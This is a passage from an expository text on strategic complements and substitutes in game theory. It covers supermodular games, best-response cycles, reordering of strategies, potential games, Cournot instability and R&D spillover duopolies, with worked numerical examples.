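The rival wants to play 0 if the player plays 0, and 1 otherwise. Both best responses increase, and the largest equilibrium is (1, 1). But a player who thinks her rival is equally likely to play 0 or 1 does best with action 2, which earns 2 for certain, while the other actions earn 1.5 on average. Her action is then above its largest equilibrium value. This is possible because the payoffs violate single crossing. Moving from 1 to 2 raises her payoff when the rival plays 0 but not when the rival plays 1. When each player chooses only one action, single crossing rules out best responses above the largest equilibrium in cases like this.

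Milgrom and Roberts proved a similar result for learning. They require only that each player eventually stops choosing actions that would be dominated if her rivals stayed within the range of their recent play. This condition covers players who respond to their rivals' latest actions, players who respond to the average of all past play (known as fictitious play), and players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Play then ends up in, or approaches, the range between the smallest and largest equilibria. This doesn't hold for games in general. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle forever.

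If the equilibrium is unique, the two bounds coincide. The game is then dominance solvable: repeated elimination leaves each player with a single action. All these learning processes also converge to the equilibrium from any starting point, so best-response cycles are impossible as long as every player keeps getting turns to respond.

Uniqueness is often easy to check. Suppose the price game had two equilibria, and let $d$ be the most that either firm's price differs between them. Each firm's price changes by a quarter as much as its rival's, so $d$ is at most $d/4$, which is only possible if $d = 0$. Milgrom and Roberts use a similar argument to prove uniqueness for several common forms of demand, including logit.

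Milgrom and Roberts warn that the bounds can be too wide to be useful when a game has several equilibria. In the game where writers earn a share of $Q_i^2/5$, no effort and full effort are both equilibria, so the bounds exclude nothing. That game also has a mixed equilibrium where each writer works with probability one half. This equilibrium is fragile, because a writer who thinks her rival is even slightly more likely to work than not will work for certain. Vives and Vravosinos cite a result by Federico Echenique and Aaron Edlin that, in strictly supermodular games, equilibria of this kind are unstable under a broad class of learning rules.

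### Which equilibrium the players prefer

Suppose each player's payoff rises, or at least never falls, when the others raise their actions. Then everyone likes higher equilibria at least as much as lower ones. To prove it, let $y$ and $z$ be equilibria with $y \geq z$, and write $y_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except player $i$. Then

$$U_i(y) \;\geq\; U_i(z_i, y_{-i}) \;\geq\; U_i(z).$$

The first inequality holds because $y_i$ is a best response to $y_{-i}$, and the second because the others' actions are higher in $y$ than in $z$.

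The proof does not use strategic complementarity, which matters because it guarantees a largest and a smallest equilibrium. The largest is then the best equilibrium for every player, and the smallest is the worst. In the last example, the two writers earn 0.15 each when both work and nothing when neither does. Milgrom and Roberts describe the same problem within a firm. If the managers all share the firm's profit and their decisions are complements, the most profitable plan is an equilibrium, but managers who adapt to one another may settle on a worse one.

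Quality spillovers do not guarantee that a writer gains when rivals put in more effort, since the writer can still lose readers to them. If every player loses when the others do more, the ranking reverses and the smallest equilibrium is best for everyone. If some players gain and others lose, the largest equilibrium is best for those who gain and worst for those who lose. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of a new technology whose users benefit from each other's adoption. People the old technology served badly prefer the equilibrium with the most adoption, which is the one that people it served well like least.

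Even the best equilibrium is usually not the best outcome the players could achieve. In the price game, each firm earns 32 at the equilibrium price of 4, but both would earn 36 if they charged 6. They cannot sustain this, because a firm whose rival charges 6 does better by charging 4.5, which earns it 40.5. (The ranking concerns the players only. The firms' customers would rather pay 4.)

Milgrom and Roberts also show that if an outside change makes higher actions more worthwhile for every player, neither the smallest nor the largest equilibrium can fall. In the price game, suppose demand grows so that each firm sells $15 - 2p_i + p_j$ units. A firm whose rival still charged 4 would raise its price from 4 to 4.75. But each firm's increase leads the other to raise its price further, and the equilibrium price rises to 5.

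When there are several equilibria, a temporary change can have a lasting effect. Suppose both writers are idle and a subsidy lowers the cost of full effort from 0.3 to 0.15. Full effort adds at least 0.2 to a writer's share, so both start working. When the subsidy ends, the cost returns to 0.3, but each writer gains 0.4 from working against a rival who works, so both continue.

### How complements can still cycle

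Three players each choose 0 or 1. Player 2 wants to match player 1, player 3 wants to match player 2, and player 1 wants to match player 3. The payoff $U_i = -(x_i - x_k)^2$ expresses this, where $k$ is the player whom $i$ copies. Its cross-partial is 2 with respect to the copied player's action and 0 with respect to the other player's, so all actions are strategic complements. The pure equilibria are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1).

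Yet best responses can run through the other six profiles forever. The number above each arrow shows who moves.

$$(1,0,0) \xrightarrow{2} (1,1,0) \xrightarrow{1} (0,1,0) \xrightarrow{3} (0,1,1) \xrightarrow{2} (0,0,1) \xrightarrow{1} (1,0,1) \xrightarrow{3} (1,0,0)$$

Every move strictly raises the mover's payoff. In the first move, player 2 copies player 1, who is at 1. Player 1 wants to copy player 3, who is at 0, so she drops to 0. The upward move then passes to player 3, and a downward move follows it around the ring. The Milgrom and Roberts bounds hold throughout, but they only restrict actions to between 0 and 1.

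Two players with one-dimensional actions who take turns cannot cycle. Suppose player 1 has just moved to a best response, and player 2 responds by raising her action. Player 1 now faces a higher action, so she raises hers or stays put. Player 2 then has no reason to lower hers, and so on. From the second move onwards every change goes in the same direction, so play cannot return to a profile it has left. This holds even when a player has several best responses. By Topkis's theorem, a lower action can be a best response to the other player's increase only if her current action is equally good, and then she has no reason to move.

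For example, suppose firm 1 charges 0 and firm 2 charges 10. Firm 1 moves first and raises its price to 5.5. Firm 2 then cuts its price to 4.375, firm 1 cuts to 4.09, and all later moves are cuts too. Kukushkin (2013), in *Approximate Nash equilibrium under the single crossing conditions*, proved more generally that when two players' preferences satisfy single crossing, every sequence of best responses ends after finitely many moves if the players have finitely many actions or ignore gains below some fixed amount. Where it ends can depend on who moves first. When one of the two writers works and the other is idle, whoever moves first copies the other, and neither changes after that.

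All the conditions in this result matter. It can fail with more than two players, as Kukushkin, Takahashi and Yamamori (2005) showed by example in *Improvement dynamics in games with strategic complementarities*. They also found that if strategies have several parts, there may be starting points from which no sequence of best responses reaches an equilibrium. If one player's best response rises while the other's falls, each change of direction can cause another, as with the two creators under the proportional rule.

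Convergence also depends on whether players take turns. Olszewski considers two team members whose output is the smaller of their efforts, with a payoff of $\min(x_1, x_2) - cx_i$ and $c$ between 0 and 1. Each one's best response is to match the other. Starting from 0.2 and 0.8, they swap efforts forever if they move at the same time, but stop after one move if they take turns. Every pair of equal efforts is an equilibrium, so the Milgrom and Roberts bounds are 0 and 1. Olszewski derives tighter bounds that depend on the starting point, here 0.2 and 0.8.

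Finally, players have to choose the best available action, not just a better one. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* gives a strictly supermodular game with two players and three actions each, in which improving moves form a six-step cycle. In one step, a player drops from her middle action to her lowest and raises her payoff from 0.16 to 0.19, although her highest action would have earned 0.37. Six steps is the minimum because strict complementarity rules out cycles of four.

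Such cycles are also impossible if each payoff is a function of the player's own action multiplied by a function of her rival's. In the previous section's example, a writer's payoff was $x_i\,[(1 + x_j)/4 - 0.375]$. She gains from any increase in effort if her rival's effort is above 0.5, and from any decrease if it is below. Once both writers' efforts are on the same side of 0.5, each writer can gain only by moving further from it.

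### Which equilibria play can reach

Neary uses two restricted processes to show where best responses can lead from a given starting point, which is useful to know if they can cycle. In "contagion down", only players who want to lower their actions may move, and they continue until nobody wants to go lower. "Contagion up" is the reverse. He assumes that each player has two actions and a unique best response, though most of his results extend to more than two ordered actions.

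Running contagion down and then contagion up always leads to an equilibrium. After the downward phase, no player wants to go lower. Each upward move then makes high actions more attractive to the other players, so still no one wants to go down. When the upward moves stop, no one wants to move in either direction. The opposite order also leads to an equilibrium.

Neary proves that these are the lowest and highest equilibria that any sequence of best responses can reach from that starting point. This holds because no such sequence can take play below the profile where contagion down stops or above the one where contagion up stops. He calls the range between the two equilibria the equilibrium envelope.

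In the earlier network with a hub, her friend and two pairs, suppose the hub, both members of pair A and the inner member of pair B are high, while the friend and the outer member of pair B are low. Three players want to move, and the equilibria that can be reached depend on who moves first.

| First move | Lowest reachable equilibrium | Highest reachable equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Everyone low | Everyone high |
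| Friend goes high | Hub, friend and pair A high | Everyone high |
| Inner member of pair B goes low | Everyone low | Hub, friend and pair A high |
| Outer member of pair B goes high | Everyone high | Everyone high |

The envelope narrows in each case, and Neary proves that it can never widen, even if several players move at once. After any round of best responses, play is still at or above the profile where contagion down would have stopped. Contagion down from the new profile therefore stops no lower than before, so the lower end of the envelope cannot fall. By the same argument, the upper end cannot rise. Since each narrowing fixes the final action of at least one more player, the envelope can change at most as many times as there are players.

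Some equilibria inside the envelope may still be unreachable. In this example, play can never reach the equilibrium where the hub, her friend and pair B are high and pair A is low. Pair A will not go low until the hub does. The hub goes low only while her friend and the inner member of pair B are both low, and after that neither of them will go high before she does. She will go high again only if at least one of them is high, so she stays low permanently.

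The envelope also need not shrink to a single equilibrium. In the copying ring, it runs from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) at all six profiles of the cycle. But each of those profiles is one move from an equilibrium. At (1, 0, 0), for example, if player 1 moves instead of player 2, everyone is at 0. If the two dissatisfied players are equally likely to move at each step, play completes one lap of the cycle with probability 1/64. More generally, play in Neary's games can always reach an equilibrium in at most two moves per player, so if every player who wants to move always has some fixed chance of moving next, play eventually settles with probability 1.

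## Reordering strategies when efforts are substitutes

Whether two actions count as complements depends on which direction the analyst calls "higher". In some games with negative cross-partials, reversing the order of one player's strategies makes all the cross-partials positive, so the results of the previous section apply.

### Reversing one firm's output

The standard example is competition in quantities, which Antoine Augustin Cournot modelled in 1838. Two firms each choose an output $q_i$ between 0 and 6, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus total output. Firm $i$ earns $q_i(12 - q_i - q_j)$, so the cross-partial is −1 for both firms. Each firm's best response, $6 - q_j/2$, falls as the other produces more.

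Now describe firm 2's choice by the capacity it leaves idle, $r_2 = 6 - q_2$. The profits become

$$U_1 = q_1(6 - q_1 + r_2), \qquad U_2 = (6 - r_2)(6 - q_1 + r_2).$$

Differentiating $U_1$ by $q_1$ and then by $r_2$ gives 1. Differentiating $U_2$ by $r_2$ gives $q_1 - 2r_2$, and differentiating that by $q_1$ also gives 1. Both cross-partial derivatives have changed from negative to positive. The best responses, $q_1 = 3 + r_2/2$ and $r_2 = q_1/2$, are now both increasing. They meet at $q_1 = 4$ and $r_2 = 2$, so each firm produces 4.

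Vives and Vravosinos credit this trick to Vives's 1990 article and note that all the results for supermodular games carry over. For example, the duopoly is dominance solvable because it has only one equilibrium.

When there are several equilibria, the reversal changes what "largest" means. Suppose two writers each decide whether to cover a story. A writer who covers it alone gains 2, each loses 1 if both cover it, and a writer who doesn't cover it gets 0. In each of the two pure equilibria, exactly one writer covers the story. If we reverse writer 2's actions, the largest equilibrium is the one where writer 1 covers the story and writer 2 doesn't. This equilibrium is the best for writer 1 and the worst for writer 2, so they will not agree on which to play.

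### Three firms, or two firms with opposite signs

With a third firm in the market, all three pairs of firms have a cross-partial of −1. Reversing firm 2's output makes the cross-partial positive for its pairs with firms 1 and 3 but leaves firms 1 and 3 as substitutes for each other. Reversing firm 3's output as well makes the cross-partial for firms 1 and 3 positive, but the one for firms 2 and 3 becomes negative again. A pair's sign changes only if exactly one of its firms is reversed. Since there are three firms and only two directions, at least two firms always share a direction, and their cross-partial stays negative.

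Reversal also fails for two players if one faces complements and the other substitutes. Reversing the order of either player's strategies multiplies both cross-partials by −1, so the player who faced complements now faces substitutes, and vice versa.

In *Monotone Comparative Statics in Games with both Strategic Complements and Strategic Substitutes*, Monaco and Sabarwal (2012) give a Cournot example with a one-way spillover. An incumbent's skilled employees leave for an entrant, and the entrant's unit cost falls as the incumbent produces more. If an extra unit from the incumbent lowers that cost by more than it lowers the price, the entrant responds to higher incumbent output by producing more. The incumbent still produces less when the entrant's output rises.

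In another of their examples, a police force chooses enforcement $x$ and a criminal chooses a level of crime $y$. The criminal's payoff is $\sqrt{y}/(2 + xy)$, so his best response is $y = 2/x$. The police lose $x + y^2/x$ (with their cost parameter set to 1), so their best response is $x = y$. The only equilibrium is $x = y = \sqrt{2}$. If both start at 1 and the criminal moves first, he raises crime to 2, the police raise enforcement to 2, he cuts crime to 1, the police cut enforcement to 1, and the cycle repeats. Play also cycles from any other positive starting level of enforcement except $\sqrt{2}$, where the criminal's first move reaches the equilibrium.

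More generally, when each player has a single action and a unique best response, opposite signs allow at most one pure equilibrium. Suppose there were two, and the police chose more enforcement in one of them. The criminal would then commit no more crime in that equilibrium than in the other, so the police, who respond to less crime with less enforcement, would not choose more enforcement there. Opposite signs therefore remove the problem of choosing between pure equilibria, but they do not guarantee that one exists, as matching pennies shows.

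### Neary's theorem for networks

The argument about three firms depends on all three affecting one another. If firms 1 and 3 sold in separate markets and only firm 2 sold in both, reversing the order of firm 2's strategies alone would be enough. Neary (2026), in *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, identifies exactly which patterns of influence allow this.

In Neary's model, each player chooses one of two actions, and a link joins two players if either one's action ever affects the other's incentives. A network is bipartite if the players split into two groups and every link runs between the groups, as with buyers and sellers. Neary proves that swapping the labels of some players' actions can turn a game of substitutes into a game of complements, or vice versa, if and only if the network is bipartite. If it is, relabelling everyone in one group works because every link then has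 exactly one relabelled player. Conversely, if some relabelling works, every link must join a relabelled player to one who is not, so the relabelled players form one group and the rest form the other.

A network is bipartite exactly when it contains no odd cycle (a closed loop with an odd number of links). For example, suppose four players in a ring each want to do the opposite of the player before them. If we swap the labels 0 and 1 for players 1 and 3, each player now wants to copy the player before them, as in the copying ring of the previous section. The copying game has equilibria where everyone plays 0 and where everyone plays 1, which are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) in the original labels. Relabelling only renames profiles, so any best-response cycles in the copying game carry over too.

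Three players in such a ring have no equilibrium. Player 2 must differ from player 1, and player 3 must differ from player 2, so players 1 and 3 must play the same action. But player 1 wants to differ from player 3. Best responses run through six profiles, with the number above each arrow again showing who moves:

$$(1,0,0) \xrightarrow{3} (1,0,1) \xrightarrow{1} (0,0,1) \xrightarrow{2} (0,1,1) \xrightarrow{3} (0,1,0) \xrightarrow{1} (1,1,0) \xrightarrow{2} (1,0,0)$$

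Unlike in the copying ring, only one player wants to move at each of these profiles, so play cannot leave the loop. From the two remaining profiles, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), any single move leads into the loop.

Neary shows that on every network that isn't bipartite, some two-action game of substitutes has no pure equilibrium. He picks an odd cycle and makes each player's incentive to differ from the player before outweigh the influence of all other neighbours. He gives everyone off the cycle an action that is best whatever the others do. Bipartite networks are therefore the only ones where every two-action game of substitutes has a pure equilibrium.

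Particular games on other networks can still have equilibria, though this is not guaranteed. Suppose three writers each want to cover a story only when neither of the others does. All three affect one another and no relabelling produces complements, yet the game has three pure equilibria, each with one writer covering the story.

### Echenique's characterization

Neary's relabelling reverses the order of all of a player's strategies, one player at a time. An analyst could be much more liberal and allow any order on strategy profiles that makes best responses increase. In *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*, Echenique (2001, published 2004) asked which games have such an order. He counts a game as one of strategic complementarities if some order on the profiles makes them a lattice and the joint best response increasing.

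If a game has at least two pure equilibria, its strategy profiles can always be ordered so that best responses are increasing. One such order puts one equilibrium at the bottom and another at the top, and leaves all other profiles incomparable with one another. Every comparison between distinct profiles then involves the bottom or the top. Best responses map each of these two equilibria to itself and every other profile to one that lies between them, so they preserve the order.

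Suppose there is exactly one equilibrium, best responses are unique, and all players respond at once to the previous profile. Echenique proves that a total order, which ranks every pair of profiles, can make best responses increasing if and only if there are no cycles, meaning that no profile other than the equilibrium ever returns to itself.

No ranking of the profiles can be preserved by best responses if two different profiles $x$ and $y$ are best responses to each other. If $x$ ranked below $y$, then the response to $x$, which is $y$, would have to rank no higher than the response to $y$, which is $x$, a contradiction. Conversely, in a finite game where every profile leads to the equilibrium, we can rank profiles by how many rounds they need to reach it, with fewer rounds ranking higher. Best responses preserve this ranking because each round brings every profile other than the equilibrium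 one round closer. If two profiles need the same number of rounds, the one with the higher-ranked best response ranks higher.

The result has several qualifications.

- The order ranks joint profiles, and it need not come from ranking each player's own actions. "Higher" may then have no meaning for a single player.
- In a finite game with one equilibrium, having no cycles is the same as converging from everywhere. In an infinite game it is weaker. Rotating a disc by an irrational fraction of a turn fixes only the centre and never returns any other point to its start, but no other point approaches the centre. A suitable order still makes this rotation increasing.
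- When players have several best responses, the equivalence is looser. If the number of best responses is always finite, the absence of cycles still guarantees an order, but only one where *some* best response to a higher profile is at least as high as some best response to a lower one. A game can have such an order and still have cycles.
- Orders that leave some profiles incomparable can permit cycles even with a unique equilibrium, if the lattice is infinite and lacks some of its bounds.

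Nearly all games with two players and two actions each either have no pure equilibrium, as in matching pennies, or have complementarities in this sense. Even some zero-sum games have such complementarities.

Echenique calls this a negative result, because a property that so many games share has little predictive power. Under the order he constructs for games with several equilibria, the smallest and largest equilibria are the lowest and highest strategy profiles in the game, so the bounds of Milgrom and Roberts exclude no profiles. A different order does not always help. When two players with two actions each want to match, simultaneous best responses swap the two mismatched profiles, so no suitable order can rank one above the other. Since the four profiles must form a lattice, the two equilibria have to be its top and bottom.

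His conclusion is about complementarity *alone*. He compares complementarity to compactness in mathematics, which is easy to obtain for most spaces but still useful when combined with other facts about them.

### Does the order belong to the game?

Echenique treats the order on strategies as the analyst's tool, since a game is described only by its players, strategies and payoffs. The opposing view is that effort, price and output have a natural order that is part of the model. Vives and Vravosinos observe that under a natural order the theory has a fairly narrow scope, because best responses in many games fall or change direction. They add that most games qualify if the analyst may choose the order after finding the equilibria, but they consider this of little practical use.

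The duopoly reversal lies between these positions. It avoids the main objection to Echenique's construction, which is that an order built around known equilibria cannot help to find them. An analyst can choose the reversal from the signs of the cross-partials before knowing any equilibrium, and then use it to find one.

The natural order also matters if the question is about effort itself. If a platform wants to know whether a subsidy makes writers work harder, showing that it leads to a "higher" equilibrium under a reversed order is not enough, because one writer may work more and the other less in that equilibrium. Echenique found a related limit on reordering. Suppose the subsidy changes the response to one profile from $e$ to $e'$ and the response to another from $e'$ to $e$. Then no order can make the subsidy raise every response, because it would have to rank each of $e$ and $e'$ above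 the other.

### Aggregative games

Some games of substitutes have equilibria without any reordering. In an aggregative game, a player's payoff depends only on her own action and a summary of everyone's actions, such as their sum. The three writers who each want to cover a story alone are playing an aggregative game, because each cares only how many others cover it. Cournot competition is also aggregative, because a firm's profit depends only on its own output and its rivals' total output.

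Vives and Vravosinos show that, when actions are one-dimensional, a pure equilibrium exists if every player's best response falls as the others' total rises and satisfies a continuity condition that still permits jumps. The equilibrium is unique if the slope of each best response is also always above −1, so that each player offsets less than all of any change in the others' total.

Working backwards from the total shows why. Suppose three Cournot firms face a price of $12 - Q$, where $Q$ is total output, and have no costs. Firm $i$'s best response to the others' output, $Q - q_i$, is $q_i = \frac{1}{2}(12 - (Q - q_i))$, which simplifies to $q_i = 12 - Q$. The three outputs add up to $Q$ only if $3(12 - Q) = Q$, so $Q = 9$ and each firm produces 3. No other total works, because the left side falls as $Q$ rises while the right side increases. The same argument holds whenever the slope of the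 best response is between −1 and 0.

Dubey, Haimanko and Zapechelnyuk show in *Strategic complements and substitutes, and potential games* that aggregation also guarantees a pure equilibrium when strategies are not continuous, such as when Cournot firms can produce only whole units. Various adjustment processes converge to an equilibrium in their games. Kukushkin (2015) extends a line of work that William Novshek began in 1985. He proves in *Cournot tâtonnement in aggregative games with monotone best responses* that players who take turns playing best responses cannot cycle under a broad class of aggregates, including sums, even if those responses jump.

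The summary must be a single number. Kukushkin illustrates this with a three-player ring of substitutes like the one above, in which players respond to a sum of lists that record who did what, and there is no equilibrium. This limits the method for writers who build on each other's work. If one rival's reporting helps a writer and another's only takes her readers, she can't work out her best response from their combined effort alone.

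### Potential games and the three-firm oscillation

A potential is a function $P$ of all players' actions that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever she alone changes her action. A profile that maximizes $P$ is a pure equilibrium, since a player who could gain by moving would raise $P$ further. Players who take turns making profitable moves cannot cycle, because every move raises $P$. In the simplest case, all players have the same payoff, and that payoff is the potential.

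With smooth payoffs on intervals, a potential exists when the two players in every pair have the same cross-partial, whatever its sign. All pairs of Cournot firms in the example have −1, and their potential is

$$P = 12(q_1 + q_2 + q_3) - q_1^2 - q_2^2 - q_3^2 - q_1q_2 - q_1q_3 - q_2q_3,$$

as long as the price is not negative. It reaches its maximum of 54 when each firm produces 3.

Suppose all three firms start at 4. If they respond simultaneously, each sees its rivals producing a combined 8 and cuts its output to 2. Each then sees its rivals producing a combined 4 and goes back to 4. If they take turns instead, firm 1 cuts to 2, firm 2 then cuts only to 3, and firm 3 only to 3.5.

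| Round | Simultaneous outputs | Potential | Outputs in turn | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 4, 4 | 48 | 4, 4, 4 | 48 |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 48 | 2, 3, 3.5 | 53.25 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 4 | 48 | 2.75, 2.88, 3.19 | 53.93 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 48 | 2.97, 2.92, 3.05 | 53.99 |

Each firm's cut would raise the potential by 4 if that firm moved alone. When all three cut at once, they overshoot the equilibrium and the potential is unchanged. The game has a unique equilibrium and a potential, but by Echenique's theorem no total order of its profiles makes best responses increasing. Eliminating dominated strategies leaves every output from 0 to 6, because each is a best response to something the rivals might do. In the duopoly, only an output of 4 survives.

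Theocharis published this instability result in 1960. Cánovas, Puu and Ruiz explain in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered* that with $n$ firms, linear demand and constant unit costs, each round of simultaneous best responses multiplies the gap between total output and its equilibrium value by $-(n-1)/2$. The gap changes sign each round, and its size halves with two firms, stays the same with three, and grows with four or more. They point out that the Swedish economist Palander had made the argument in 1939.

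The growth stops when outputs reach zero. Cánovas and colleagues prove that with five or more firms with equal costs, play approaches a two-round cycle unless total output starts exactly at its equilibrium value. In the example's market, every firm would alternate between producing 6, the monopoly output, and producing nothing. The cycle depends on firms moving simultaneously and expecting their rivals to repeat their last outputs, so it is a weak prediction about real markets. It does show that simultaneous play need not reach the equilibrium, even when there is only one.

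Potentials and complementarity are more closely connected in two-player games. In a later version of his paper, Echenique shows that nearly all finite two-player games with a potential have complementarities under some order. This holds even if the potential only has to rise when the mover's payoff rises. Simultaneous play by two players consists of two interleaved sequences of alternating moves, so if alternating moves cannot cycle and there is only one equilibrium, simultaneous play cannot cycle either.

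A game can have a potential even if players 1 and 2 are complements while players 2 and 3 are substitutes. *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* goes further by studying a class of games where a player's best response to a rival may rise, fall or stay the same depending on what others do. In finite games of this class, players who best-respond in turn always reach an equilibrium.

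Reordering still requires that both players in a pair treat their actions as complements or both treat them as substitutes. Ewerhart (2017) proves that in a smooth game with even a weak form of potential, this must hold for any two players at an interior equilibrium. The police and the criminal respond to each other in opposite directions at their interior equilibrium, so their game has no such potential. The leader and the underdog in a contest for a fixed prize can also respond to each other in opposite directions.

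## Finding the sign when research spills over to a rival firm

When part of a firm's research leaks to a competitor, the competitor may respond with more research or with less. The duopoly model of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin is simple enough to show exactly where this response changes sign. As before, firm $i$'s unit cost is $A - x_i - \beta x_j$, where $\beta$ is the fraction of research that leaks. Firm $i$ pays $\gamma x_i^2/2$ for its research. The firms then choose how much of an identical product to make, and its price is $a$ minus total output.

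### From research to profit

The second stage has to be solved first, because a firm choosing its research looks ahead to the sales it will make. If the unit costs are $c_i$ and $c_j$, firm $i$'s best output is $(a - c_i - q_j)/2$. Solving this together with the rival's best output gives

$$q_i = \frac{a - 2c_i + c_j}{3}.$$

A firm that cuts its own unit cost by 1 therefore produces 2/3 more, and a firm whose rival cuts its cost by 1 produces 1/3 less. Now put in the costs and write $k = a - A$ for the gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the unit cost before research:

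$$q_i = \frac{k + (2-\beta)x_i + (2\beta - 1)x_j}{3}.$$

Each firm's margin (price minus unit cost) equals its output in this equilibrium, so its sales earn $q_i^2$ and the whole game reduces to a choice of research:

$$U_i = \frac{[k + (2-\beta)x_i + (2\beta-1)x_j]^2}{9} - \frac{\gamma x_i^2}{2}.$$

The cross-partial derivative is

$$U_{ij} = \frac{2(2-\beta)(2\beta-1)}{9},$$

which is negative when less than half of the research leaks and positive when more than half does.

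### Why one half

A cost saving applies to every unit a firm sells, so it is worth more to a firm that sells more. A rival's research therefore encourages a firm's own research if it raises the firm's output, and discourages it if it lowers that output. Each unit of the rival's research lowers the firm's cost by $\beta$ through the spillover, which raises the firm's output by $2\beta/3$. It also lowers the rival's cost by a full unit, which reduces the firm's output by $1/3$. The two effects cancel at $\beta = 1/2$, because a firm's output responds twice as strongly to its own cost as to its rival's.

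The model has no effort complementarity, so the interaction comes entirely from the square in the profit function, as in the earlier example where the reward was proportional to squared quality.

*Spillover feedback loops and strategic complements in R&D*, which studies large leaks, gives an example of how they arise: Intel develops a Microsoft patent further, and Microsoft builds Intel's improvement into its next invention. In a 1990 erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin suggest that $\beta$ is larger for generic, early-stage research, which is harder to keep to oneself than development for a particular application. They suggest it is also larger when products are standardised, because that makes someone else's results easier to use, and when firms have agreed to cooperate.

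### Complements can mean less research

Firms whose research levels are strategic complements do not necessarily spur each other on to a lot of research. For example, with $k = 1$, $\gamma = 2$ and research between 0 and 1, the best response is a straight line whose slope, by the earlier formula, is $2(2-\beta)(2\beta-1)/[9\gamma - 2(2-\beta)^2]$.

| | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.8$ |
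|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the best response | −0.19 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Equilibrium research per firm | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Fall in each firm's unit cost | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Profit per firm | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Research if the firms choose it jointly | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.8 turns the firms' research from substitutes into complements but cuts equilibrium research by a third. The slope depends on $2\beta - 1$, but the level depends mostly on $2 - \beta$, which falls as $\beta$ rises. This term measures how much a firm's research raises its own output after the leak has strengthened its rival. A positive slope means only that a firm would do more research if its rival did more, and here the effect is small. If the rival does 0.1 more, the firm does about 0.01 more.

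Less research can leave these firms better off. Their unit costs fall by exactly the same amount at $\beta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.8$, but they earn more at $\beta = 0.8$ because each gets more from its rival's research and pays for less of its own.

The last row follows from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's main comparison. Firms that choose their research jointly but still compete in the product market do more research than competing firms if $\beta$ exceeds one half, and less if it is below. The threshold is the same because a rival's research raises a firm's profit exactly when it raises the firm's output. Each firm would therefore like its rival to do more research when the spillover is large and less when it is small, but neither takes this into account when it acts alone. In both cases, the socially efficient amount of research is higher than either competition or this kind of cooperation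 produces.

### Equal leakage and stability

If research spills over at the same rate in both directions, the two firms' cross-partials are equal and the earlier results apply. The game is supermodular when the spillover rate is above one half, and when the rate is below one half, it becomes supermodular if we reverse the order of one firm's research levels. In both cases a pure-strategy equilibrium exists, and the firms cannot cycle if they take turns best-responding.

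The firms may still not reach the symmetric equilibrium. *The R&D investment decision game* states the usual stability condition, that both best-response slopes be smaller than 1 in absolute value. With $\beta = 0.2$ this requires $\gamma$ above 0.96, although profit is concave in a firm's own research as soon as $\gamma$ exceeds 0.72. Suppose $\gamma = 0.8$ and each firm can do at most 1.5 units of research. The best response is then $5 - 3x_j$, capped at 1.5. Both firms choosing 1.25 is an equilibrium, but if one deviates slightly and they then take turns responding, they end up with one firm at 1.5 and the other at 0.5. If they move simultaneously, starting from 1.5 each, both drop to 0.5, then return to 1.5, and the cycle repeats.

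### One-way leakage

Research need not leak equally in both directions. One firm may publish and the other keep secrets, or one may have engineers who are better at taking products apart. Let $\beta_i$ be the fraction of the rival's research that reaches firm $i$. The same derivation gives

$$U_{ij} = \frac{2(2-\beta_j)(2\beta_i - 1)}{9}.$$

The factor $2 - \beta_j$ is always positive, so only the incoming spillover determines the sign. Research levels are strategic complements for firm $i$ if it receives more than half of its rival's research, however much of its own research spills over to the rival. If one firm receives more than half and the other less than half, their best responses slope in opposite directions, and no reordering of strategies can change that.

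Suppose firm 1 receives 0.9 of firm 2's research and firm 2 receives 0.1 of firm 1's. The slopes are

$$\frac{3.04}{9\gamma - 7.22} \quad\text{and}\quad -\frac{1.76}{9\gamma - 2.42}.$$

When the firms take turns, each full round multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by the product of the two slopes. At $\gamma = 1$ the slopes are 1.71 and −0.27, so their product is −0.46 and play spirals inwards. The product reaches −1 at $\gamma \approx 0.906$, and play spirals outwards for smaller $\gamma$.

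The formulas apply only while both firms produce something. If the firms have equal costs before research and $k = 1$, firm 1's research drives firm 2's output to zero once $\gamma$ falls below 1.14. Firm 2 then has no reason to do research, so play stops well before the outward spiral could begin. A spiral can occur only if the firm that learns more starts at a disadvantage.

So let $a = 4$, with unit costs before research of 3.5 for firm 1 and 3.1 for firm 2. Firm 1 is the laggard who learns quickly. The outputs become

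$$q_1 = \frac{0.1 + 1.9x_1 + 0.8x_2}{3}, \qquad q_2 = \frac{1.3 + 1.1x_2 - 0.8x_1}{3}.$$

If research stays between 0 and 1.5, all outputs and unit costs are positive. Firm 1's profit is concave in its own research if $\gamma$ exceeds 0.802, and firm 2's is if $\gamma$ exceeds 0.269. Starting with firm 1 at 1.5, the firms respond in turn as follows.

| Who moves | Research chosen, $\gamma = 1$ | Research chosen, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
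|---|---|---|
| Firm 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Firm 1 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Firm 2 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Firm 1 | 0.83 | 1.50 |
| Firm 2 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Firm 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Firm 2 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Firm 1 | 0.69 | 1.50 |

At $\gamma = 1$, play approaches the equilibrium, where firm 1's research is 0.66 and firm 2's is 0.26. At $\gamma = 0.9$ there is also an equilibrium, at 1.05 and 0.18, but play reaches it only by starting there. Firm 1's heavy research takes customers from firm 2, which nearly stops doing research. Firm 1 then has little to learn from firm 2, so it cuts its own research. Firm 2 recovers its sales and starts researching again. Firm 1 can then draw on firm 2's new results, and it raises its research to the limit.

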